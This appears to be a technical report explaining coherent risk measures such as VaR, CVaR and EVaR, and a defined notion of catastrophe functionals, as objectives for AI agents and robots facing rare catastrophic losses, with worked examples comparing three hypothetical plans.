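# Coherent risk measures and catastrophe functionals as objectives for AI agents facing rare, severe outcomes

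## Why is an average not enough when the worst outcomes are rare?

An AI agent that plans or learns needs an objective, which is a number for ranking its possible courses of action. The usual objective is the average result. Coherent risk measures and catastrophe functionals are alternatives for activities that nearly always go well but very occasionally go terribly. A coherent risk measure scores the whole range of possible losses and puts extra weight on the worst ones. A catastrophe functional depends only on outcomes classed as catastrophic, and the designer either adds it to the objective as a penalty or sets a limit on it. Coherent risk measures came out of finance in the late 1990s and have an exact, widely accepted definition, but "catastrophe functional" is not an established term, so anyone using it needs to define it first.

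### Losses, distributions and policies

When a plan's result is uncertain, its loss L is a random number that measures how badly things turn out. Larger values are worse, and a gain is a negative loss. The distribution of L is the list of values it can take, each with its probability. The expectation, also called the mean or average, is the sum of those values, each multiplied by its probability. A quantile is the loss level that corresponds to a chosen probability. For example, the 95% quantile is the smallest level that L stays at or below with probability at least 95%. The tail is the range of large, unlikely losses beyond a high quantile. Alpha is the share of worst outcomes under consideration, so alpha = 5% refers to the worst one in twenty. Many papers use rewards instead of losses, or write alpha for the other 95%, so their formulas may look different from the ones here.

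Agents usually make a series of choices, and the standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward or cost at every step. A policy is the rule that tells the agent what to do in each state, or after each history. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, use city drainage as an example. The agent sets the valves in a stormwater network, the weather is the source of randomness, and the cost might be the volume of water that exceeds the capacity of the storage tanks.

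L is the total cost of one run, or episode. Each policy produces its own distribution of L, so choosing a policy means choosing among distributions. To compare them, the agent needs a risk measure, which is a rule that turns each distribution into a single number. The expectation is the simplest risk measure, and the great majority of MDP research optimises it. Rigter thinks this is good enough for most applications, but it causes problems in the rest.

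### Three plans

Three made-up plans show what goes wrong. The column headed VaR uses a measure explained below the table.

| Plan | What happens | Mean loss | VaR at 5% | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loses 100 with probability 1%, otherwise nothing | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| B | Always loses 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | Loses 10,000 with probability 0.01%, otherwise nothing | 1 | 0 | 10,000 |

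An agent that minimises the mean loss is indifferent between A and C and prefers either to B. Over a million runs, the losses total about a million under A or C and exactly two million under B, so someone who faces the choice repeatedly and can absorb each loss as it occurs should not choose B.

The case for using the average depends on the agent facing the choice many times and being able to recover from a loss. If a loss of 10,000 wrecks the reservoir or kills the patient, there are no later runs in which good results can make up for it. And an agent that faces the choice only once will lose either nothing or 10,000, not the average. Wang and Chapman point out more generally that a rule based on the mean ignores every other feature of the distribution, including its spread and the size of its upper tail.

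Banks long relied on a different summary, value-at-risk (VaR), which is the loss level that L exceeds with probability at most alpha. In symbols,

VaR_alpha(L) = the smallest z such that P(L > z) ≤ alpha.

Plan A has a 1% chance of losing more than 0. This is below alpha = 5%, so its VaR at that level is 0. Plan C's VaR is 0 for the same reason. An agent that minimises VaR at this level therefore assigns no risk to either plan, and C's VaR would stay at 0 even if its loss rose from 10,000 to 10 million.

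Lowering alpha does not fix this. At 0.5%, the VaR of A jumps to 100 while that of C remains 0, so C looks like the safest plan. The danger in C shows up only once alpha drops below 0.01%, and to choose that level the designer would have to know roughly how rare the disaster is. This is because VaR marks where the tail begins but does not measure the losses inside it. Rigter warns that it can understate the worst outcomes when the tail is fat, meaning that very large losses are more likely than a bell curve would suggest.

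At the other extreme, an agent can judge each plan by its largest possible loss. It then picks B, which seems sensible here. But it would still pick B if the chance of disaster in plan C were one in a trillion, because it ignores probabilities. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) uses self-driving cars to show the problem with both extremes. A car built never to crash "would never leave the garage", but few passengers would be reassured to hear that a car does not crash on average.

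Worst-case design has a good record in some fields, especially aerospace. Wang and Chapman consider it suitable only if engineers can bound the disturbances with reasonable certainty, the bounds do not shift in unforeseen ways, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. The first two conditions are hard to meet for an agent operating in a city or on the internet. The approach Wang and Chapman call risk-averse falls between averaging and worst-case design. It considers both the size of a loss and its probability, and gives bad outcomes more weight than an average would.

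### Can a bigger number rescue the average?

An expectation can account for a rare disaster if the disaster is assigned a large enough loss. Suppose the designer decides that the bad outcome in plan C should count as a loss of 30,000. The mean loss of C becomes 3, and the agent now ranks C below B. The two plans break even when that loss is 20,000. More generally, an agent that minimises the mean will accept a certain loss c to avoid an event of probability p whenever the loss from that event exceeds c/p.

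A defender of averages can therefore reply that averaging is fine and the designer wrote down the wrong losses. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should value outcomes by their utility, meaning how much each outcome matters to them, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theory of rational choice on expected utility in 1944. The same idea can be applied to losses by giving large ones disproportionately more weight before averaging. If every loss is squared, for instance, the means become 100 for A, 4 for B and 10,000 for C, so the agent now prefers B to A and A to C.

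Someone still has to choose the stretch, and they may not be able to know the right one. The break-even loss is c/p, so a tenfold error in p, the probability of a disaster that may never have happened, causes a tenfold error in the break-even loss. In plan C, for example, if the chance of disaster is 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the break-even loss is 200,000 instead of 20,000.

Much the same scaling appears when the designer adds the disaster to the objective as a separate term. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, study objectives that add an expected loss to a weight times an "extreme-risk term", such as the probability of a rare event. They argue that the weight should be roughly one divided by that probability at the best solution. A much smaller weight leaves the objective effectively the same as the average alone, while a much larger one makes the solution extremely conservative. The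 designer therefore needs a fair estimate of the probability at the best solution before setting the weight.

Engineers also object on practical grounds. Majumdar and Pavone say that adjusting the losses until a robot behaves as intended can quickly become "cost function hacking", and that careless adjustment can make the robot act irrationally. Rigter adds that large artificial penalties make it harder to tell what the algorithm is optimising, especially where the original reward had a clear meaning. These are reasons to doubt that people will apply expected utility well by hand, but they don't refute the theory.

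A deeper problem is that nobody can write down the value of every outcome. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that human preferences are too complex to codify, so an agent always optimises a stand-in for them. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and the code's performance in regular simulated trials. A count of outages alone gives the same weight to an hour-long outage on one street and a month-long outage across a region.

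Money is not obviously a better measure of harm. Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, calculated that US gross domestic product would fall by at most 2.5% if the country lost all its irrigation water and all its agricultural produce. An agent that measured harm by GDP would therefore treat the loss of a country's food supply as about as bad as a mild recession.

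Chichilnisky also argues mathematically against expected utility. Economists commonly assume that utility has an upper and a lower limit, partly to avoid the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has an infinite expected value but hardly anyone would pay much to play it. With these limits, for any two options with different expected utilities, there is a probability so small that changing the outcomes of events rarer than that cannot reverse their ranking. This is because a bounded loss multiplied by a tiny probability changes expected utility too little to close the gap.

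If plans A and B have average losses of 1 and 2, an agent that minimizes average loss prefers A. If losses can only run from 0 to 10,000, changing what happens in an event with probability below about 1 in 10,000 can't make the agent prefer B. Chichilnisky concludes that expected utility is "insensitive to small-probability events". That is somewhat stronger than the argument supports, because the cut-off depends on the two plans and on the limit on losses. If the limit is raised to a million, the cut-off falls to about 1 in a million. Still, someone can easily set a limit without much thought, and in doing so they also decide how rare a disaster must be before it can't change the agent's choice.

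### From bank capital to AI agents

The search for something better than the mean began with investors. In the 1950s Harry Markowitz proposed weighing a portfolio's average return against its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Variance is a flawed measure of danger because unusually good results raise it just as unusually bad ones do.

By the late 1990s the standard tool in finance was VaR. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, the abstract of a talk, Heath complained that using VaR could discourage diversification, the practice of spreading money over several investments so that they do not all fail together. In a paper also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), he and three co-authors had listed four properties that a sound measure ought to have and called any measure with all four coherent. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach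 to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit that paper with starting the theory. The theory was meant to help regulators and financial institutions decide how much capital a risky position requires, and insurers face a similar question about their reserves. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR in its market risk guidelines with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a coherent measure defined as the average loss over the worst share alpha of outcomes.

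Matthias Heger introduced several risk measures to machine learning in 1994, including one close to VaR. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) extended policy gradient methods, a standard way of training agents, to coherent risk measures. These methods repeatedly make small changes to the policy in the direction that improves the objective.

Two years later, Majumdar and Pavone made the case to roboticists, who they thought had given the choice of risk measure very little attention. They imagined a Robot Certification Agency that requires a deposit before a robot can be released, large enough to convince the agency that the owner can cover any costs the robot might incur. The size of the deposit measures the robot's risk, just as the capital a bank needs to cover possible losses measures the risk of its portfolio.

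In safe reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error under a limit on harm, most methods still limit only the mean cost per episode, according to *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). In the paper's example, a policy has a budget of 25 per episode. It incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within budget, but the worst tenth of episodes averages four times the budget. A common training method adjusts its penalty according to the gap between mean cost and budget, so two policies with the same mean receive the same correction, however different their tails.

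### What "catastrophe functional" means

Researchers use the word catastrophe in several ways. For Chichilnisky, a catastrophic risk is a low-probability event that can bring major and typically irreversible losses. Marklund and colleagues call an agent catastrophic when the value it achieves falls below a safety threshold, set between what an ignorant agent would achieve and what a highly capable agent pursuing an arbitrary goal would. Lam and Meesena's extreme-risk term is the closest published concept to a catastrophe functional, but it is broader because it can be either the probability of a rare event or a VaR at a high level.

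This report uses a narrower definition. We first choose a set of catastrophic outcomes, for example every outcome in which L is at least 1,000. A catastrophe functional is any quantity that depends only on what happens within that set, such as the probability of landing in it or the expected severity of the harm there. Changing ordinary outcomes doesn't affect it unless they become catastrophic. Chichilnisky describes a power company that wants to deliver as much electricity as possible while keeping the probability of a blackout low. The blackout probability is a catastrophe functional, but the average amount of electricity delivered is not, because it also depends on what happens when there is no blackout.

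The comparison then depends on where the line is drawn. With the line at 1,000, plans A and B have no chance of catastrophe and C has a 0.01% chance. Lowering the line to 50 raises A's chance to 1%, a hundred times C's.

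## What makes a risk measure coherent, and which ones are in use?

A coherent risk measure turns the whole random loss L into one number, ρ(L), without needing a line between catastrophes and ordinary losses. It must satisfy four axioms. Artzner and colleagues wrote the axioms with banks' investments in mind, but each also has a meaning for an agent choosing between plans.

### The four axioms

Under the first axiom, monotonicity, a plan that never costs more than another cannot count as riskier. If L ≤ L' in every outcome, then

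ρ(L) ≤ ρ(L').

Some popular measures break this rule, even though it seems obvious. Majumdar and Pavone compare two robot controllers in four equally likely situations. The first costs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. A robot that minimises the mean plus the variance gives the first a score of 3.75 and the second 3.4375, so it picks the second, whose cost is never lower and is sometimes higher. This happens because raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 reduces the variance by more than it increases the mean.

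In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) finds the same flaw in a familiar kind of safety margin, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. For example, a plan that gains 100 with probability 1% and otherwise changes nothing has a mean loss of −1 and a standard deviation of almost 10. Its mean plus one standard deviation is about 9, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so the plan looks worse even though it can't lose anything.

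The second axiom is translation equivariance. If every outcome costs an extra c, the risk goes up by exactly c:

ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c.

Risk is then in the same units as loss, and the agent ranks a plan with a risk of 20 equal to a certain loss of 20. Adding the same fixed loss to every plan can't change their ranking.

Positive homogeneity is the third. For any number k ≥ 0,

ρ(kL) = kρ(L).

An agent that obeys positive homogeneity makes the same choice whether its designer records damage in dollars or cents. It must also treat twice the actual damage as exactly twice the risk, and this second requirement is much more contentious.

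The last axiom, subadditivity, is about combining losses:

ρ(L + L') ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(L').

L and L' might come from two robots, or from two parts of one robot's job. The risk of L + L' is never more than the sum of their separate risks. A safety team can therefore give each part a risk budget and check the parts one at a time. If each part stays within its budget, the total risk stays within the combined budget.

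Homogeneity and subadditivity together imply convexity. For any weight w between 0 and 1,

ρ(wL + (1 − w)L') ≤ wρ(L) + (1 − w)ρ(L').

Convexity makes risk easier to minimize. Rockafellar shows that if the loss in every outcome is a convex function of the decision, then its risk is also convex in the decision. A downhill search on a convex function can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. This helps with portfolios and some control problems, but much less with agents built on neural networks, because their losses are not convex in the network's parameters.

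### Where value-at-risk fails

The mean and the worst case satisfy all four axioms. VaR satisfies the first three but not subadditivity.

Two independent losses each equal 100 with probability 4% and zero otherwise. The 5% VaR of each is 0, because the chance of losing anything is below 5%. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the 5% VaR of the total is 100. Two plans can therefore each be riskless as measured by VaR, yet have a substantial risk when the agent carries out both.

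The gap grows with the number of tasks. With 25 such tasks, each would pass a check requiring its 5% VaR to be zero, but the chance of at least one loss of 100 would be about 64%.

Minimising VaR can even lead an agent to make failures coincide. If a shared fault causes both losses together with probability 4%, the total loss is 200 with that probability and the 5% VaR of the total falls from 100 to 0. An agent that minimises VaR would prefer this to independent failures, even though the mean loss is the same and a loss of 200 is 25 times as likely.

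### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR repairs this by averaging over the tail instead of marking where it starts:

CVaR_alpha(L) = (1/alpha) × the integral of VaR_u(L) for u from 0 to alpha.

In the example, the worst 5% of outcomes for a single loss consists of the 4% in which the agent loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the CVaR is 80. For two independent losses together, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% in which the agent loses 200 and another 4.84% in which it loses 100, so the CVaR is 103.2. This is less than 160, the sum of the separate CVaRs, which is consistent with subadditivity. If the two losses always occur together, the CVaR of the total is the full 160, because there is no diversification to reduce it.

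The first calculation has to include the 1% of harmless outcomes for the measure to be coherent. If we instead average every loss at or above VaR, a single loss has a VaR of 0, so the average covers all outcomes and equals 4. The two losses together have a VaR of 100, and the average loss at or above that level is about 102, far more than 4 + 4. Rockafellar recalls that people believed for a while that careless tail measures of this kind were coherent. The problem arises when a single loss level has a lump of probability, as often happens in simulations with a limited number of runs. Counting just enough of the lump to make up the share alpha fixes it.

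In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, gave the measure its most useful form:

CVaR_alpha(L) = the minimum over z of { z + (1/alpha) × E[max(0, L − z)] }.

The formula works like an insurance calculation in which the agent sets aside an amount z and pays 1/alpha for each unit of expected loss beyond it. Raising z slightly adds that amount to the total but reduces the payment by P(L > z)/alpha times as much, so the total falls until P(L > z) is alpha or less. The lowest z that achieves the minimum is therefore VaR, and the minimum is CVaR. For the two independent losses, z = 100 gives 100 + 20 × 0.0016 × 100 = 103.2, as before.

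With this form, the agent can search for a plan and for z at the same time, without finding the tail first. It needs only an average, which it can estimate from samples. When the loss is linear in the decision and the number of outcomes is finite, the problem becomes a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the method to distributions in which a single loss value can have positive probability.

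According to Rockafellar, hardly anyone had found a coherent measure that was useful in practice before CVaR. CVaR is now a standard choice. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) describe VaR and CVaR as pervasive in risk-averse reinforcement learning. They list collision avoidance, HIV treatment and the timing of liver transplants among the field's high-stakes applications.

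### Why CVaR cannot separate plans A and C

Plan A loses 100 with probability 1%, plan B always loses 2, and plan C loses 10,000 with probability 0.01%. In the worst 5% of outcomes, A loses 100 in one case out of 5 and C loses 10,000 in one case out of 500, so both have a CVaR of 20. B has a CVaR of 2.

An agent that minimises 5% CVaR therefore chooses B, unlike an agent that minimises the mean, but both agents are indifferent between A and C. The tie follows from a general formula. For an all-or-nothing catastrophe with probability p and severity 1,

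CVaR_alpha = min(1, p/alpha).

As long as the probability of catastrophe, p, is below alpha, CVaR is the expected loss multiplied by 1/alpha. It therefore ranks such catastrophes exactly as the mean does, and is more cautious only when comparing them with certain or frequent losses. Once p reaches alpha, CVaR stops rising. With alpha at 5%, a 6% chance of a catastrophe and a 60% chance of the same catastrophe have the same CVaR, so an agent already above 5% would gain nothing by reducing the probability unless it could bring it back below 5%.

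The designer can separate A from C by lowering alpha below 1%. Their scores are 100 and 200 at 0.5%, and 100 and 1,000 at 0.1%. As with VaR, choosing alpha well requires some idea of how rare the disaster is, but a bad guess matters less because CVaR never gives C a score of zero.

### Risk as the worst of several models

There is a second way to describe coherent measures, and it explains the tie. Let P be the agent's model, with probability p_i for outcome i, and let 𝒬 be a set of alternative distributions Q. With finitely many outcomes, every coherent risk measure has the form

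ρ(L) = the largest value of E_Q[L] over all Q in 𝒬,

and every formula of this form gives a coherent measure. This is the dual representation. Rockafellar calls the set a risk envelope, and choosing a coherent measure amounts to choosing an envelope. One can think of an opponent who may replace the agent's model with any distribution in the set, and who picks the worst one for whatever plan the agent proposes.

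The proof starts with the set of Qs. For a single Q, the average E_Q[L] satisfies all four axioms, and taking the largest average over the set preserves the first three. It also preserves subadditivity, because the Q that is worst for L + L' gives L and L' averages no larger than their own worst cases.

Now start with a coherent ρ and look for the set. With n outcomes, a loss is a list of n numbers, and ρ is a convex function of that list. At any point on the graph of a convex function there is a flat surface that touches the graph there and never rises above it. So for each loss L there are numbers q_1, ..., q_n such that every other loss M satisfies

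ρ(M) ≥ ρ(L) + q·(M − L),

where q·M stands for q_1M_1 + ... + q_nM_n. Setting M = 0 gives q·L ≥ ρ(L). Setting M = 2L and using homogeneity gives q·L ≤ ρ(L). The two are therefore equal, and the inequality reduces to ρ(M) ≥ q·M for every M.

The numbers q_i are also probabilities. To see that none is negative, let M be a gain of 1 in outcome i only. By monotonicity ρ(M) ≤ 0, so −q_i ≤ ρ(M) ≤ 0. By translation equivariance, a certain loss of 1 has risk 1, so the q_i add up to at most 1, and a certain gain of 1 has risk −1, so they add up to at least 1. Each L therefore has a distribution under which its average loss equals ρ(L) and the average of any other loss is at most that loss's risk. Together these distributions form the set 𝒬.

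The common measures differ in how far Q may stray from P:

| Risk measure | Distributions in the set |
|---|---|
| Mean | Only P itself |
| CVaR | Every Q with q_i ≤ p_i/alpha for each outcome |
| EVaR | Every Q with relative entropy from P of at most log(1/alpha) |
| Worst case | Every Q on the outcomes that P treats as possible |

For CVaR at 5%, the opponent can make any outcome up to 20 times as likely. The probability of plan A's disaster rises from 1% to 20%, and that of plan C's from 0.01% to 0.2%. Both expected losses rise from 1 to 20 because the cap doesn't depend on how rare the disaster is.

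Other sets suit designers who trust only part of a model. In one of Rockafellar's examples, the designer splits the outcomes into groups, fixes the probability of each group, and assumes the worst outcome in each group. Suppose a drainage agent has reliable probabilities for dry weather (90%), rain (9%) and storms (1%) but knows little about how any of them will unfold. If the worst losses in the three groups are 0, 10 and 1,000, the risk is 0 + 0.9 + 10 = 10.9. None of these sets accounts for an outcome that the designer left out of the model.

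### Entropic value-at-risk

Amir Ahmadi-Javid set a different limit on the opponent in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012). It uses relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(Q‖P) = the sum over outcomes of q_i log(q_i/p_i).

EVaR is the largest average loss over all distributions Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/alpha). CVaR is the largest average loss over those with q_i/p_i ≤ 1/alpha in every outcome. Any Q that meets the CVaR condition has relative entropy at most log(1/alpha), so it also meets the EVaR condition. EVaR is therefore never below CVaR, which is never below VaR. This ordering guarantees that if the EVaR of a loss is at most 0, the probability of a positive loss is at most alpha (*Risk-Aware Robotics*, 2024).

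There is also a formula that avoids searching over distributions. By Chernoff's inequality, for any θ > 0 the chance that L reaches z is at most E[exp(θL)]/exp(θz). Setting this limit equal to alpha, solving for z and taking the smallest result gives

EVaR_alpha(L) = the smallest value over θ > 0 of (1/θ) log(E[exp(θL)]/alpha).

This is strictly an infimum, because in some cases the formula only approaches its greatest lower bound as θ grows without limit. EVaR is finite only if the expectation is finite for some θ, so it is infinite for losses with very heavy tails.

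As *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, the opponent produces the worst distribution by multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(θL), with θ at its best value, and rescaling the results to add up to one. For plan A at 5%, this raises the probability of disaster from 1% to about 77%, so EVaR is about 77. For plan C, it raises the probability from 0.01% to about 40%, so EVaR is about 3,980. An agent that minimises 5% EVaR can therefore tell the two plans apart, and it strongly prefers A.

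It can do so because relative entropy limits the average of log(q_i/p_i) under Q, not each ratio separately. Multiplying a tiny probability by several thousand uses little of the allowance if the outcome is still fairly unlikely afterwards. The opponent makes plan C's disaster almost 4,000 times as likely and plan A's 77 times as likely.

This causes a problem when the probabilities get even smaller. The table shows three measures for a catastrophe of severity 1, with alpha at 5%.

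| Probability | Mean | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.26 |
| One in a billion | 0.000000001 | 0.00000002 | 0.17 |

When the catastrophe's probability falls from 1% to one in a billion, a factor of ten million, EVaR falls by a factor of less than five. An agent that minimises 5% EVaR would accept a guaranteed loss of about a sixth of the catastrophe's severity to eliminate a one-in-a-billion chance of it. Even at alpha = 50%, it would accept a loss of about 4% of the severity. This is close to the worst-case attitude that keeps the self-driving car in the garage. The result also depends heavily on whether the designer gave a far-fetched disaster a probability of one in a billion or zero.

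The measures differ much less when losses follow a bell curve. For such losses, *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) gives formulas in which VaR, CVaR and EVaR all equal the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. At the 5% level, the multiples are about 1.64, 2.06 and 2.45. For plan C, the same three measures give 0, 20 and about 3,980, so someone who compared them only on bell-curve losses might wrongly conclude that the choice hardly matters.

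Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti also point out that CVaR stays the same when losses below VaR shrink. An agent that minimises CVaR alone therefore has no reason to do its routine work well, so long as its worst outcomes don't change. EVaR depends on the whole distribution and falls when these smaller losses shrink, provided the loss follows a continuous distribution. A simpler remedy is to minimise a weighted average of the mean and CVaR, which is also coherent.

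### The entropic risk measure

EVaR has an older relative, the entropic risk measure, which keeps θ fixed:

Ent_θ(L) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θL)].

The entropic risk measure is close to the mean when its parameter θ is small and close to the worst case when θ is large. It is monotone, translation-equivariant and convex. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) identifies two limitations: the measure depends on the scale of the rewards, so it is not coherent, and θ is hard to interpret.

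Plans A and B show the problem of scale. With θ = 1, plan A scores about 95.4 and plan B scores 2, so the agent chooses B. If the designer records losses in hundreds and leaves θ at 1, plan A becomes a 1% chance of losing 1 and scores 0.017, while plan B becomes a certain loss of 0.02. The agent now chooses A, although the plans are the same.

Rescaling θ along with the units would avoid this mistake, but subadditivity would still fail. In the new units, two copies of plan A's loss that occur together score about 0.062, nearly twice the sum of their separate scores, 0.034.

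The entropic measure does have a clear standing in the theory of choice. The logarithm is an increasing function and θ is positive, so minimising Ent_θ(L) is the same as minimising E[exp(θL)]. If W = −L is the agent's gain, that is the same as maximising

E[−exp(−θW)],

which is expected exponential utility. The entropic measure therefore belongs to the tradition of Bernoulli and von Neumann, with one particular way of stretching large losses. It also behaves well over many steps: *RASR* (2022) classes it as dynamically consistent, unlike CVaR and EVaR.

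EVaR is the smallest value of Ent_θ(L) + log(1/alpha)/θ over all θ. If L doubles, the minimizing θ halves, and this inverse scaling restores homogeneity. The minimizing θ is about 0.058 for plan A and about 0.0009 for plan C, so EVaR scores the two plans with different utility functions.

The next table gives the scores of all three plans. It includes one more coherent measure from Rockafellar's tutorial, the mean plus the upper semideviation. The upper semideviation is like a standard deviation but counts only results worse than the mean.

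| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| VaR at 5% | 0 | 2 | 0 | No |
| CVaR at 5% | 20 | 2 | 20 | Yes |
| Mean plus upper semideviation | 10.9 | 2 | 101 | Yes |
| EVaR at 5% | 77 | 2 | 3,980 | Yes |
| Entropic, θ = 0.01 | 1.7 | 2 | 9,079 | No |
| Worst case | 100 | 2 | 10,000 | Yes |

Only the entropic measure ranks A first, B second and C last. An agent with that ranking accepts a modest gamble but will give something up to avoid an enormous one, which is arguably what many people would want. So a measure can violate the axioms and still rank a given set of plans sensibly, at least when θ is suitably chosen.

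### Law invariance, spectral measures and Kusuoka's theorem

The four axioms allow some strange measures. In one of Rockafellar's examples, a planner picks a single future outcome and sets ρ(L) equal to the loss in that outcome. This measure is coherent, but it ignores every other possible outcome.

A risk measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution of the loss L, so two plans with the same distribution always have the same risk. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with two equally likely outcomes. One plan has a loss of 1 in the first outcome and 10 in the second, and the other plan has a loss of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. A law-invariant measure assigns both plans the same risk.

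CVaR, EVaR and the mean all have this property. It lets an agent estimate risk from a record of total losses without knowing what caused each one. The drainage measure above lacks it because it fixes the odds of dry weather, rain and storms. The designer has a good reason to fix them, since the odds of a storm are more reliable than the odds of what happens during one.

Majumdar and Pavone want robots to satisfy one more axiom. Losses are comonotone if they rise and fall together, so that moving from one outcome to another never makes one loss larger and the other smaller. Comonotone additivity requires the risk of their sum to equal the sum of their risks, because neither can offset the other. Mathematicians call coherent measures with this property and law invariance spectral, or distortion, risk measures. Leaving aside any weight on the single worst outcome, they have the form

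ρ(L) = the integral of φ(u) VaR_u(L) for u from 0 to 1,

where the weights φ(u) are never negative, never increase as u grows, and integrate to 1. Small values of u correspond to the worst losses, so worse losses never get less weight than milder ones. CVaR is the spectral measure that gives equal weight to everything in the worst share alpha and no weight to the rest.

Any spectral measure is also a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. CVaR at 100% is the mean, and CVaR approaches the worst case as the level approaches zero. A designer could give half the weight to the mean and half to CVaR at 0.1%. Plan A then scores 50.5, plan B scores 2 and plan C scores 500.5. An agent with this objective takes routine performance into account and distinguishes A from C, without EVaR's extreme response to one-in-a-billion events.

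The mathematician Shigeo Kusuoka proved in 2001 that CVaR is the building block for all law-invariant coherent measures, spectral or not. Under mild technical conditions, each of them has the form

ρ(L) = the largest value, over a set of weightings ν, of the average of CVaR_a(L) with the levels a weighted by ν.

A spectral measure needs only one set of weights over the levels of the tail, whereas EVaR needs many because it is coherent and law-invariant but not comonotone additive. Delbaen's *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (2015) identifies the comonotone measure closest to EVaR among those that are more cautious. Under Kusuoka's theorem, a designer's choice reduces to how much weight to give each level of the tail and whether one set of weights is enough.

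Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the risk measure from people. An algorithm would infer the measure that best explains people's choices under risk in a given task, and the robot would then use it. The drawback is that the measure would also reflect people's biases about rare events.

### Infinitely many outcomes and the Fatou property

One of the technical conditions behind these results is the Fatou property, which becomes relevant when the number of outcomes is infinite. Delbaen (2000), in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, extended the theory to general models of this kind. Suppose losses L_1, L_2, L_3 and so on all stay within a common bound and converge to a loss L. The Fatou property requires that

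ρ(L) ≤ the lower limit of ρ(L_n) as n grows.

If every approximation has a risk of at most 10, then so does the loss that they approximate.

A risk measure can satisfy all four axioms and still fail when a problem is approximated. Suppose the outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and let ρ(L) be the limit superior of the loss along this list. This ρ satisfies the axioms. Let L_n be 1 in the first n outcomes and 0 in the rest. Each L_n has a risk of 0, because its loss is 0 far along the list. But as n grows, L_n converges to a loss of 1 in every outcome, which has a risk of 1. An engineer who approximated this loss by counting the harm in more and more outcomes would measure zero risk at every stage.

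The dual representation fails here too. Every distribution in the set would have to give each L_n an average loss of at most 0, so it could assign no probability to any outcome on the list. With the Fatou property, genuine probability distributions are enough for the representation. The property holds automatically when there are finitely many outcomes, so anyone working with a finite set of simulated scenarios can ignore it. Rockafellar's definition of coherence includes a similar requirement, called closedness.

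### Should risk grow in proportion to size?

In 2002, Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied proposed dropping positive homogeneity. They kept monotonicity and translation equivariance, replaced subadditivity with convexity, and called the result convex risk measures. Their reason was that an investor who has to sell a very large holding pushes the price down, so a holding ten times as large may be more than ten times as risky.

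Convex measures have a dual representation of their own:

ρ(L) = the largest value of E_Q[L] − a(Q) over all distributions Q,

where a(Q) is a penalty that is larger for less believable distributions. A coherent measure either admits a distribution or excludes it, whereas a convex one can admit it at a discount. For the entropic measure, a(Q) is KL(Q‖P)/θ. Rockafellar treats both kinds as legitimate and calls them coherent in the basic and the extended sense.

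Majumdar and Pavone defend homogeneity for robots by arguing that multiplying all costs by a constant just changes the units. This is convincing for switching from dollars to cents, but less so when the accident itself gets bigger. If one delivery drone crashes into a crowd, an ambulance can reach the injured, but if a hundred crash at once, hospitals may not be able to treat everyone.

A supporter of homogeneity can answer that L should already include the overloaded hospitals. The loss from a hundred crashes would then be more than a hundred times the loss from one, and the axiom would be harmless. This answer works only if L measures the harm correctly. If L is a stand-in, such as repair costs or litres of floodwater, a convex measure can add some of the missing caution about very large accidents. The designer must then choose a parameter such as θ, whose meaning depends on the units of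 L.

### Is combining activities always safer?

Subadditivity has critics too, especially in banking. When two banks merge, heavy losses in one can bring down the other, whereas limited liability would have protected it if they had stayed separate. If the regulator also lowers the capital requirement because the merged bank looks diversified, the bank has less money to cover heavy losses in both halves at once.

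Subadditivity compares the risk of L + L' with the risks of L and L', assuming that combining the losses changes neither of them in any outcome. If joining two activities changes their losses, the total is no longer L + L', and the axiom does not apply to it. Such cases do not contradict the axiom, but they make separate risk budgets less useful. Suppose an engineer tests two robots separately and then connects them to one control system, so that a fault in either can spread. The sum of the risks measured in the two tests is then no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the risk of the pair.

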